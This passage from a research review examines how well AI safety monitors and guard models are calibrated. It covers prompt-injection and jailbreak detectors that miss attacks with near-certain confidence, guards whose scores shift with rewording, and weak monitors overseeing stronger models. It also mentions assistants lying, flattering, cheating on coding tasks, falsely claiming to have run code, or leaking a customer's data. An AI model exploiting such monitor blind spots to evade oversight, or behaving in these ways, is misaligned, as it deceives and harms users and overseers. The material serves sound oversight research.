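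In October 2026, Messoudi and Mansar found similar swings in smaller and newer monitors. Four of their six datasets concern monitoring. WildGuardMix and Aegis contain prompts with harm labels, S-Labs contains prompt injections, and ATBench contains records of AI agents' actions. The table gives the ECE of the risk score, with AUROC in brackets. GPT-6-Luna, Solar-Decide and Span-01 are commercial decision models from OpenAI, Upstage and Respan.

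| Monitor | WildGuardMix | Aegis | S-Labs | ATBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.085 (0.950) | 0.277 (0.929) | 0.474 (0.968) | not tested |
| Jev | 0.034 (0.963) | 0.183 (0.936) | 0.185 (0.947) | 0.076 (0.768) |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.103 (0.925) | 0.297 (0.864) | 0.262 (0.888) | 0.230 (0.842) |
| Solar-Decide | 0.104 (0.893) | 0.356 (0.865) | 0.337 (0.840) | 0.274 (0.688) |
| Span-01 | 0.189 (0.765) | 0.500 (0.565) | 0.441 (0.288) | 0.101 (0.779) |
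| Kev, as released | 0.121 (0.835) | 0.257 (0.834) | 0.225 (0.944) | 0.255 (0.457) |
| Kev, fine-tuned | 0.119 (0.934) | 0.109 (0.919) | 0.024 (0.995) | 0.059 (0.938) |
| Logistic regression | 0.042 (0.946) | 0.037 (0.934) | 0.087 (0.996) | 0.151 (0.882) |

Qwen3Guard was worst calibrated on the dataset where it ranked items best. Jev was the best calibrated monitor on WildGuardMix, although its 95% interval overlaps with that of the logistic regression. On Aegis, which also consists of prompts with harm labels, Jev's ECE was more than five times as high as on WildGuardMix. Its highest ECE in the study was 0.290, on a dataset about which scientific papers are relevant to a query. Although that isn't a monitoring task, TypeSafe sells Jev for general decisions, so the result is still a reason to test its probabilities locally before relying on them.

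Jev's low expected calibration error (ECE) on ATBench is limited evidence that its confidence can be trusted. The test set has only 250 items, so the 95% interval for the ECE runs from 0.064 to 0.141, and Jev's AUROC there was only 0.768. Span-01's AUROC on S-Labs was 0.288, which is worse than guessing (0.5).

### Confidence on attacks

Liu and colleagues also tested guards on a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. WildGuard scored 0.928 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, but its ECE was 0.349. Most guards had higher ECE on the jailbreak prompts than on the responses to them.

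WildGuard's figures in this study are mostly evidence of underconfidence, although Lek and colleagues cite the study as evidence of overconfidence under jailbreaks. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of labels that are wrong. WildGuard's F1 of 0.928 means that at most 13.4% of its labels were wrong. If F1 and ECE were measured on the same prompts, at least 0.215 of the ECE comes from underconfidence, where WildGuard's labels were right more often than its confidence implied. This is a milder problem than confidently passing attacks, but it still matters to an operator with a high threshold, because an attack that scores 0.6 is labeled correctly and still passes a threshold of 0.8.

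Overconfidence is clearer in the newer guard models. In Lek and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard ranked items better than LLaDA-Guard on average but had a substantially higher rate of errors with more than 90% confidence.

Biswas focused on missed attacks when testing three small prompt-injection detectors. One is ProtectAI-v2, an encoder classifier from the company ProtectAI, and the other two are versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless items in a set of direct prompts, then kept that threshold on four other sets. The table shows each detector's miss rate, followed by its false-alarm rate.

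| Test set | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct injections | 55% / 1% | 53% / 1% | 84% / 1% |
| Harmful instructions inside documents | 65% / 40% | 22% / 15% | 90% / 3% |
| Instructions inside documents that change the model's behaviour | 69% / 40% | 69% / 15% | 97% / 3% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 14% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 20% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | no attacks / 46% | no attacks / 19% | no attacks / 13% |

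Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. Biswas concludes that when these detectors miss, they give their wrong answer with near certainty.

Missed attacks score below the threshold by definition, so thresholds of 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021 guarantee most of that result. The need for such low thresholds is better evidence. For Prompt-Guard-2 86M, a 1% false-alarm rate on direct prompts required a threshold of 0.004, and more than half of the direct attacks still scored below it. The attack-only ECE, which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.766 on the same set, so the average direct attack scored only 0.234.

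Pooled ECE can hide poor calibration on attacks. On harmful instructions inside documents, Prompt-Guard-2 86M had a pooled ECE of 0.062 but an attack-only ECE of 0.907. The set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that scored everything zero would have had a pooled ECE of 0.072, only slightly worse than Prompt-Guard-2's.

Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of the attacks and had an AUROC of 0.894. Its scores ranked attacks above non-attacks fairly well, even though the average attack scored only 0.093. A threshold of 0.004 would have caught most of the attacks, but an operator who read the scores as probabilities would have dismissed many of them.

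Biswas found a similar pattern with a much larger detector, the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to detect injections. On instructions that change the model's behaviour, it missed 80.5% of attacks but had an AUROC of 0.909 and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. The threshold set on the direct prompts was far too high for these documents, and a lower one would have caught many more attacks. ProtectAI-v2's AUROC on the same attacks was 0.424, so moving its threshold would not have helped much.

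### Scores that change with the wording

A monitor should give nearly the same score to two texts with the same meaning. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on a small and a large version of each of three guard models. They used a language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to reword responses and discard rewordings that changed the meaning. They counted how often at least one rewording changed a guard's label.

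The smaller version changed its label more often in all three families, though the difference was negligible for Granite Guardian. Llama Guard 3's flip rate was 50.9% with 1 billion parameters and 44.5% with 8 billion. ShieldGemma's was 35.0% with 2 billion and 29.8% with 9 billion, and Granite Guardian's was 28.4% with 2 billion and 27.9% with 8 billion. The researchers also wrote and checked 15 to 18 ways to refuse a request and a similar number of ways to agree with a user. The smaller guards' scores varied more across these too, especially across the agreements.

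These flip rates are equally weighted averages over three groups of responses. Each guard changed its label on fewer than 1% of the responses it had confidently called safe, but on 36% to 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe. The large Granite Guardian flipped 60.0% of its confident unsafe labels and the small one only 35.7%. These groups may have been very small, since 60.0% could be three responses out of five and 35.7% could be five out of 14. The evidence that small guards are less stable is therefore suggestive at best.

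Some of the flips may also be correct, because some rewordings probably changed the meaning, and a guard should then change its score. When Qwen, at its base setting, judged two sentences from a standard set of sentence pairs to have the same meaning, human similarity ratings agreed only 64% of the time.

Pinneri and Louizos next fine-tuned each guard to give all rewordings of a response similar scores, without using any safety labels. On BeaverTails, a dataset of responses with human labels, the ECE of Llama Guard 3 fell from 0.283 to 0.185 for the small version and from 0.256 to 0.183 for the large one. ShieldGemma improved slightly. Granite Guardian became more consistent, but its ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.089 for the small version and from 0.087 to 0.127 for the large one. Pinneri and Louizos take the improvements as a sign of a deep connection between consistency and calibration, but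 Granite Guardian is a counterexample. A guard can be consistently wrong, so consistency alone need not produce accurate probabilities.

Lek and colleagues also found that guards react to the wrong features of a text. They revealed prompts to the guards a tenth at a time and recorded the risk score at each step. Several guards' scores jumped from near zero to near one when a single suspicious phrase appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more gradually. The sudden jumps may explain some of those guards' overconfidence.

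Another test paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. A guard that judges only the response should give the same score both times. Qwen3Guard's average risk score rose by 0.386 when the prompt was unsafe, and the share of responses it labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. For LLaDA-Guard, the increases were 0.099 and 6 points. Scores barely changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses. A high risk score for a response can therefore partly reflect an unsafe prompt, even when the response is safe.

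### How far the test sets explain the errors

Some of the variation comes from how researchers run the tests. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard appear in both the 2024 test by Liu and colleagues and the 2026 test by Lek and colleagues, with five datasets in common:

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3, 2024 test | Llama Guard 3, 2026 test | WildGuard, 2024 test | WildGuard, 2026 test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.139 | 0.071 | 0.338 | 0.206 |
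| ToxicChat | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.198 | 0.080 |
| XSTest | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| BeaverTails | 0.323 | 0.266 | 0.232 | 0.127 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.253 | 0.074 | 0.233 | 0.060 |

The 2026 figure is lower in all ten comparisons, often by about half or more. Differences in the guard's instructions, how scores were extracted, which items were selected or how they were binned could all contribute. ShieldGemma 9B shows an even larger gap on BeaverTails, with an ECE of 0.211 in Lek and colleagues' test and 0.483 in Pinneri and Louizos's. A difference of 0.05 between two guards in separate studies is therefore very weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

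Base rates account for a smaller share of the variation than one might expect. In Messoudi and Mansar's test sets, 44.4% of WildGuardMix prompts were harmful, compared with 67.0% of Aegis prompts. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on WildGuardMix, and harmful and harmless prompts get the same spread of scores on Aegis as they did there. Its scores on Aegis will be too low, because more of the prompts at every score are harmful. The resulting ECE is:

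ECE = (new base rate − old base rate) × (1 − D)

D is the average score of harmful items minus the average score of harmless ones. For a calibrated monitor, it follows from the Brier score and the base rate b:

D = 1 − Brier score / (b × (1 − b))

The change in base rate can probably explain a little under half of the increase in Jev's ECE from 0.034 to 0.183 on Aegis. Jev's Brier score on WildGuardMix was 0.073. A calibrated monitor with that score would have a D of about 0.70, so the change in base rate would give it an ECE of about 0.07 on Aegis. On S-Labs, where half the items are attacks, the base rate explains almost none of the error. The same calculation gives an ECE of less than 0.02 there, compared with actual values of 0.185 for Jev and 0.474 for Qwen3Guard.

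The base rate has a larger effect when a monitor moves from a test set to real traffic. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, the same hypothetical monitor's scores would be too high instead of too low. Its ECE would be about 0.13, because the average harmless item would score about 0.13.

Wrong labels can also raise ECE. Each one changes the count in one bin by one item, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, ECE changes by at most 0.05. Label noise could therefore account for much of an ECE of 0.08, but it can't explain Qwen3Guard's 0.474 on S-Labs. Nearly half of the labels would have to be wrong, and Qwen3Guard could not then have reached an AUROC of 0.968 unless the label errors happened to correlate with its scores.

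Differences in safety policy are probably more important. Every dataset's labels can be reduced to "safe" and "unsafe", but labellers drew that line in different places. The HarmBench classifier, trained to judge whether attacks on a model had succeeded, had an ECE of 0.151 on HarmBench responses and 0.525 on WildGuardMix responses. Liu and colleagues name this kind of mismatch between a guard's training objective and its task as one cause of poor calibration.

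Qwen3Guard has a third label, "Controversial", for borderline material. Lek and colleagues used its strict mode, which counts that label as unsafe, while Messoudi and Mansar used only the probability on "Unsafe", which gives borderline items lower risk scores. The S-Labs labels mark whether a prompt is an injection, and an injection doesn't have to ask for harmful content. A low score from a guard designed to detect harmful content can therefore be reasonable under its own policy and still be a very poor estimate of the chance of an injection.

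The results also suggest that measured calibration depends heavily on the test set. In Lek and colleagues' test of 13 guards, the worst guard on XSTest-Response had a lower ECE (0.081) than the best guard on BeaverTails (0.105). A flaw in a particular guard is unlikely to explain this difference. The BeaverTails labels may be noisier, its policy may differ more from the guards' policies, or its responses may be harder to judge.

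Messoudi and Mansar trained two monitors on examples from the same sources as the test sets, so the monitors could learn each source's policy and base rate together. They fitted a logistic regression separately to each dataset, and it had the lowest ECE of any monitor on Aegis. They also fine-tuned Kev on about 10,000 examples from several datasets, which cut its ECE from 0.257 to 0.109 on Aegis and from 0.225 to 0.024 on S-Labs. Much of the error on those two sets therefore seems to come from a mismatch in policy or base rate that training on labels from the same source can correct.

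Local examples don't always improve calibration, however. Fine-tuning raised Kev's AUROC on WildGuardMix from 0.835 to 0.934, but its ECE barely changed, from 0.121 to 0.119. WildGuard had an ECE of 0.197 on the WildGuardMix test prompts in the 2024 study, even though the same team built the guard and the dataset.

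## When the watched model is more capable than its monitor

Most monitors do worse on text that differs from their training data, and this is harder to fix when the watched model is much more capable than its monitor. More training examples can teach a monitor an unfamiliar style, but they won't help much if it can't understand the content. A small guard model can recognise a request for a weapon and still be unable to tell whether 400 lines of optimised code contain a harmful step.

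A stronger model's errors may also look more plausible. Weak models often contradict themselves when they are wrong, and a monitor can learn to treat contradictions as a warning sign. If a stronger model rarely contradicts itself, the monitor will give its errors lower risk scores.

Operators also find it harder to get correct labels for the calibration set, the held-out data they use to correct the monitor's scores. Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 outputs a score of 0.1, and 200 of them are harmful. If the labellers recognise only half of the harmful ones, they will label 100 outputs harmful, and the monitor will look perfectly calibrated even though the correct score is 0.2.

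Using strong models as labellers doesn't reliably solve this. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tests whether monitors notice when an assistant shows a customer someone else's data. Two frontier models approved all 40 parts of an early version of the test. A simple statistical check then showed that the other person's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which gave the answer away. Three of Xu's findings no longer held after the correction.

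### Calibration by watched model

A 2024 study of guard models by Liu and colleagues provides some early evidence. They collected responses to jailbreak prompts from ten open models and calculated each guard's ECE separately on each model's responses. The original Llama Guard's ECE was 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on responses from Solar. The table compares this guard with two others on responses from four of the ten models.

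| Guard | Llama 2 | Qwen | Koala | Solar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 0.105 | 0.230 | 0.274 | 0.494 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.408 | 0.271 | 0.313 | 0.222 |
| WildGuard | 0.170 | 0.092 | 0.373 | 0.155 |

So calibration depends on the watched model, but these results aren't evidence that it depends on that model's capability. Across all ten models, Aegis-Guard-Defensive had its highest ECE on Llama 2 and its lowest on Solar, while Llama Guard showed the reverse. If Solar's responses were too sophisticated for small guards, both guards should have had high ECE on them.

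Liu and colleagues suggest that the guards learned from too narrow a range of responses. Llama Guard's training responses came from Llama models, and Aegis-Guard's came from Mistral. The guards' default biases may matter too. When the prompt and response were both blank, Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 73% and Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave it 29%. Llama 2 probably refused most of the jailbreak prompts, and a guard biased towards "safe" will look well calibrated on a set of refusals.

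The samples are also tiny, at 33 to 69 responses per watched model. With 69 responses, even a perfectly calibrated guard would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance if its confidence were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The smaller differences in the table therefore mean little, though chance can't explain an ECE of 0.494.

### Stronger models' errors are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of both the models solving problems and the models checking the solutions. They had 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each solve problems and check the solutions of all 15. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and all had known answers. The checking model, or verifier, read the problem and the solution, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". To keep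 the comparison fair, when the researchers measured how often verifiers caught wrong solutions, they used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics solutions, it missed 32% of the wrong ones written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Part of this increase could come from Qwen models sharing blind spots, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend in all three subjects. Verifiers also accepted most correct solutions from weak models and almost all of those from strong ones, so they were more likely to accept a stronger model's solution whether or not it was right.

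Zhou and colleagues also used a separate model to check the solutions for surface errors, such as contradictions. It found fewer in stronger models' solutions, which supports the idea that strong models' errors look more plausible.

A stronger verifier helped in some cases. On problems of medium difficulty, verification accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where chance is 50%. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was not much more useful as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B.

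The experiment recorded only verdicts, so it didn't measure confidence directly. But the miss rates can illustrate what might happen to a calibrated monitor. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers from any model and has the two miss rates above. The table shows how often an answer would be wrong after each verdict.

| | Weak model, 40% of answers wrong | Strong model, 10% wrong | Strong model, 40% wrong |
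|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Miss rate | 32% | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 19% | 9% | 38% |
| Wrong answers among those rejected | 82% | 16% | 53% |

If an operator calibrated this verifier on the weak model, it would give accepted answers a risk score of 0.19 and rejected answers 0.82. Both scores would be too high for a strong model that is wrong 10% of the time. The verifier misses a much larger share of the strong model's errors, but the strong model makes so few that its accepted answers are still less likely to be wrong than the weak model's.

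The last column is probably closer to what a misuse monitor faces, because users don't send fewer harmful requests when a model is more capable. If the share of bad outputs stays at 40%, the score of 0.19 is half what it should be, and it understates the errors that get past the monitor.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four simulated games to study chains of progressively stronger overseers. When the final model was 400 points above the first overseer on the Elo scale used in chess, they estimated that oversight would succeed in 9% to 52% of cases, depending on the game. They measured the overseers' win rates but not their confidence.

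### Whether models make the same mistakes

A monitor that shares the watched model's misconceptions will approve its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

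In the second set, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes even after the researchers accounted for these factors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models with a measure that uses the models' probabilities:

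κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance, averaged over all questions, that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same quantity for two independent models that give the correct option the same average probability as these two do. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy would predict. κ compares the two models' probabilities with each other and doesn't measure whether either model is calibrated.

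Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% against 41%. For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

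A small monitor from a different developer probably shares fewer mistakes with a strong watched model than a second strong model would. That helps only if the monitor is capable enough to be right where the watched model is wrong.

Kim and colleagues simulated a judge that marks other models against its own answers. It overrated weaker models, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A small monitor that behaved this way would raise false alarms, whereas Zhou and colleagues' verifiers accepted too many wrong solutions from strong models. The results probably differ because those verifiers read full, persuasive solutions, while the simulated judge only compared final answers. An operator therefore can't predict from a capability gap alone whether to expect more false alarms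 or more misses.

There is less evidence on shared errors in stated probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. Even forecasters with nothing in common would show some correlation if errors were measured against the outcome, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. All three were large models, so the result may not apply to a small monitor paired with a large model.

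### How well small models predict their own success

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) did measure confidence. Before each command-line task, they showed only the task description to two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, and a frontier model, GLM-5.2, and asked each for the probability that it would succeed. They compared these predictions with how often each model succeeded. The table gives the results for TBLite, a set of 100 tasks.

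| | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual success rate | 42% | 55% | 73% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 38 | 22 | 13 |

GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score, at 0.21 compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. On a second, harder set of tasks, overconfidence rose by two or three points for each model.

Adding the two rows of the table gives average predictions of about 80%, 77% and 86%. The three models predicted similar success rates, and the small ones were more overconfident mainly because they failed more often. On one of the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

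But monitoring is a different task from predicting one's own success. A monitor reads text that another model has already written, and it can be well calibrated about that text even if it couldn't have written it.

A second experiment in the same study is closer to monitoring. All three models scored the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. On TBLite, the attempt that GLM-5.2 scored highest had succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 55.4% for Tmax-9B and 54.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Picking an attempt at random would have succeeded 42% of the time, and picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have succeeded 85% of the time. GLM-5.2 was also the best verifier of attempts by Tmax-9B and of its own.

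This experiment tests ranking, not calibration, but one example suggests that a small verifier's scores can be very inaccurate. Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of 32 attempts at one task as successes, when only one had succeeded.

### An observer trained from the watched model

Another way to deal with the gap is to make the watched model its own monitor. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), from the research group Transluce, tests this on Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers trained the model to take on a separate "observer" role and answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether the assistant had claimed to run code that it never ran. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can use the computation behind the assistant's answers, while an outside monitor sees only the text.

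The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on five test sets covering behaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks. Two larger external models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, reached 0.684 and 0.647 after training on the same data. The researchers take this as evidence that access to the watched model's internal state helps.

The gap probably overstates the benefit of access. An external monitor with no special training reached an AUROC of 0.828, well above both trained ones, so the training data may have been a poor fit for other models. And when the monitors reasoned before stating a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3, a much larger external model, scored 0.822.

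The study covers one watched model, and its test of cheating on coding tasks has only 40 items. The tests measure how well the observer's scores rank cases but not whether the scores are calibrated, although one stage of training rewarded the observer for accurate probabilities. An observer also needs a full run of the watched model, so it takes far more compute than an activation probe, which uses the same internal activations.

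### Why a weaker monitor may be good enough

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the result is easy. Recognising harmful content can also be easier than producing it, since a monitor doesn't need to be able to plan a cyberattack to recognise a request for one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have used small specialised verifiers to improve a strong model's performance.

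A monitor trained for one task can also beat a general model at that task. In Messoudi and Mansar's tests, the small fine-tuned model Kev ranked items better than OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna on all four monitoring datasets, although Kev had trained on examples from the same sources.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares small decision models with two GPT-6 models at judging whether a text contained made-up claims. The decision models were overconfident on average, but less so than the GPT-6 models. The choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, and the choice of model only 15%. Despite low average overconfidence, most of the decision models had a confidence of 0.9 or more in between 10% and 30% of their errors.

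Xu's corrected test suggests that some failures blamed on weak monitors come from the instructions they were given. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak, but nine language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only 60.9%, where 50% is chance. More capable models did not do detectably better, although nine models are too few to detect anything but a large effect. In a separate comparison, telling models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

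Other failures come from missing information. Xu proves an upper limit for any monitor that sees a single record of what happened:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean records passed. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if leaks and clean records look alike and 1 if they never overlap. At 0, even the most capable monitor can only guess, and the only calibrated score it can give is the base rate. A stronger monitor would not help, so the operator needs to give the monitor more information, such as a second run of the same request.

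### Missing measurements

None of these studies directly measures how a monitor's calibration changes as the watched model becomes more capable. Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of both models but recorded only verdicts, and Liu and colleagues measured calibration on a handful of responses from models that they did not rank by capability. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) recorded the stated confidence of 13 judges, but the answers came from two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the judges were larger than that, so the capability gap was the reverse of the one considered here.

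A direct test would give the same prompts to several models of increasing strength from one family and have the same small monitor score all their outputs. It would need labels that don't depend on a reader's judgement, such as whether code leaks data when run. The researchers would have to report calibration separately for harmful and harmless outputs, with equal base rates for every watched model. Otherwise, a stronger model's lower error rate could look like a change in the monitor. Repeating the test with larger monitors would show how much of any change comes from the capability gap between monitor and watched model, and how much from the watched model's outputs being harder for any monitor to judge.

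## How model size and distillation affect calibration

Some developers train a small monitor directly on labelled examples. Others use distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The evidence on how size alone affects calibration conflicts, partly because researchers have used "calibration" to mean different things.

### Three comparisons of model size

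Rai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two text-classification tasks. Meta had trained each size from scratch, so the smaller models are not compressed copies of the largest. The inference task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paraphrase task is to classify whether two questions mean the same thing. The table compares confidence read from the models' label probabilities with the confidence they stated when asked for a percentage.

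| Task and model | Accuracy | Average confidence from probabilities | ECE of that confidence | Brier score | Average stated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inference, 70B | 91.1% | 80.2% | 0.110 | 0.17 | 89.8% |
| Inference, 13B | 88.3% | 83.2% | 0.055 | 0.19 | 98.7% |
| Inference, 7B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 0.22 | 99.0% |
| Paraphrase, 70B | 92.3% | 92.1% | 0.005 | 0.11 | 93.8% |
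| Paraphrase, 13B | 89.1% | 90.7% | 0.017 | 0.16 | 98.8% |
| Paraphrase, 7B | 89.0% | 90.4% | 0.014 | 0.16 | 99.0% |

The smallest model had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on inference, and the largest had the lowest on paraphrases. Rai and colleagues conclude that size and calibration have no consistent relationship.

In every row, ECE is within one percentage point of the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence, so most of it is a uniform offset. On the inference task, the largest model was the most accurate and the least confident, with confidence 11 points too low, while the smallest model's confidence happened to match its lower accuracy. A simple correction after training can often remove such an offset, so the smallest model's low ECE is a weak reason to prefer it. The largest model had the best Brier score, which also rewards discrimination, on both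 tasks.

The two smaller models' stated confidence averaged about 99% on both tasks, while the largest model's average was within two points of its accuracy.

The same researchers found no steady trend with size in two other model families. BERT-Tiny, a very small text encoder, had an ECE about two-thirds lower than BERT-base on both tasks, but its Brier score was 81% worse on inference and 38% worse on paraphrases. In image classification, the largest of three vision models was the worst calibrated, and the smallest had four to seven times the ECE of the middle one.

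*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, August 2026) tested the stated confidence of 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options because the correct one originally came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have had a perfect score.

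The table shows the five Qwen2.5 models. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
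| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

ECE fell sharply as model size increased, but the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for all 11 models on both sets. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a nearly fixed level of confidence, not because larger models expressed more doubt.

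If a model gives every answer the same confidence c, its ECE is |c − accuracy|. A guard model that is always 95% confident will therefore look well calibrated on a test where it is right 95% of the time and poorly calibrated on a harder one.

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler reported in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (September 2026) that the quality of confidence stayed roughly stable across model sizes. They tested Ministral-3-3B, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, MMLU (academic questions) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). In their simplest method, P(True), a model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to "correct", which is calculated the same way as a guard model's usual risk score.

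Kapikiran and colleagues compared P(True) with eight other methods, most of which sample four answers and ask the model to compare or judge them. When they ranked the models by the AUROC of each model's best method, the most accurate model did not come first on any of the three question sets. The table compares GPT-4.1 with the smallest model.

| AUROC | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
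| GPT-4.1, best method | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.670 |
| Ministral-3-3B, best method | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| GPT-4.1, P(True) | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.639 |
| Ministral-3-3B, P(True) | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.652 |

### How far the measures explain the disagreement

Kapikiran and colleagues call their measure calibration, but they use AUROC, which measures only discrimination. Stable AUROC across model sizes is therefore compatible with the large changes in ECE that Shen found.

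The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, because Shen also reported AUROC, which was about 0.5 for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and only 0.63 to 0.66 in the best results for larger ones. The rise was uneven. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how the researchers obtained the confidence scores. Shen's models stated their confidence as a number, using about 20 distinct values on average, whereas Kapikiran and colleagues read finely graded token probabilities. Shen's models with 3 to 4 billion parameters had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.55, compared with 0.57 to 0.67 for Ministral using P(True). This fits the Llama 2 results, where the smaller models' stated confidence was nearly constant but their underlying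 probabilities were not. The models and question formats also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The September study also tested no model below 3 billion parameters, the range where Shen found confidence least useful. Its five models came from several developers, so an unusually good small model could hide an effect of size. The study chose the best of nine methods using the test questions themselves, which makes every model look better than it would in practice, where an operator has to choose a method in advance.

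None of the three studies tested monitors. The guard models that Pinneri and Louizos compared are closer to monitors, but their results also conflict. The smaller version had the higher ECE for Llama Guard 3 but the lower ECE for Granite Guardian. Very small models look unreliable when they state their own confidence, but size is a poor predictor of calibration for scores read from label probabilities.

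An operator who replaces a large monitor with a smaller one from the same family still needs to test the new one, even if the two are equally accurate. Rai and colleagues estimated which three words most influenced each Llama 2 prediction. The largest and smallest models typically shared only about one of the three. The methods for finding influential words are somewhat unstable, but the result is a reason to expect the two monitors to make different mistakes. A threshold chosen for one may therefore not suit the other.

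### How a student learns from its teacher

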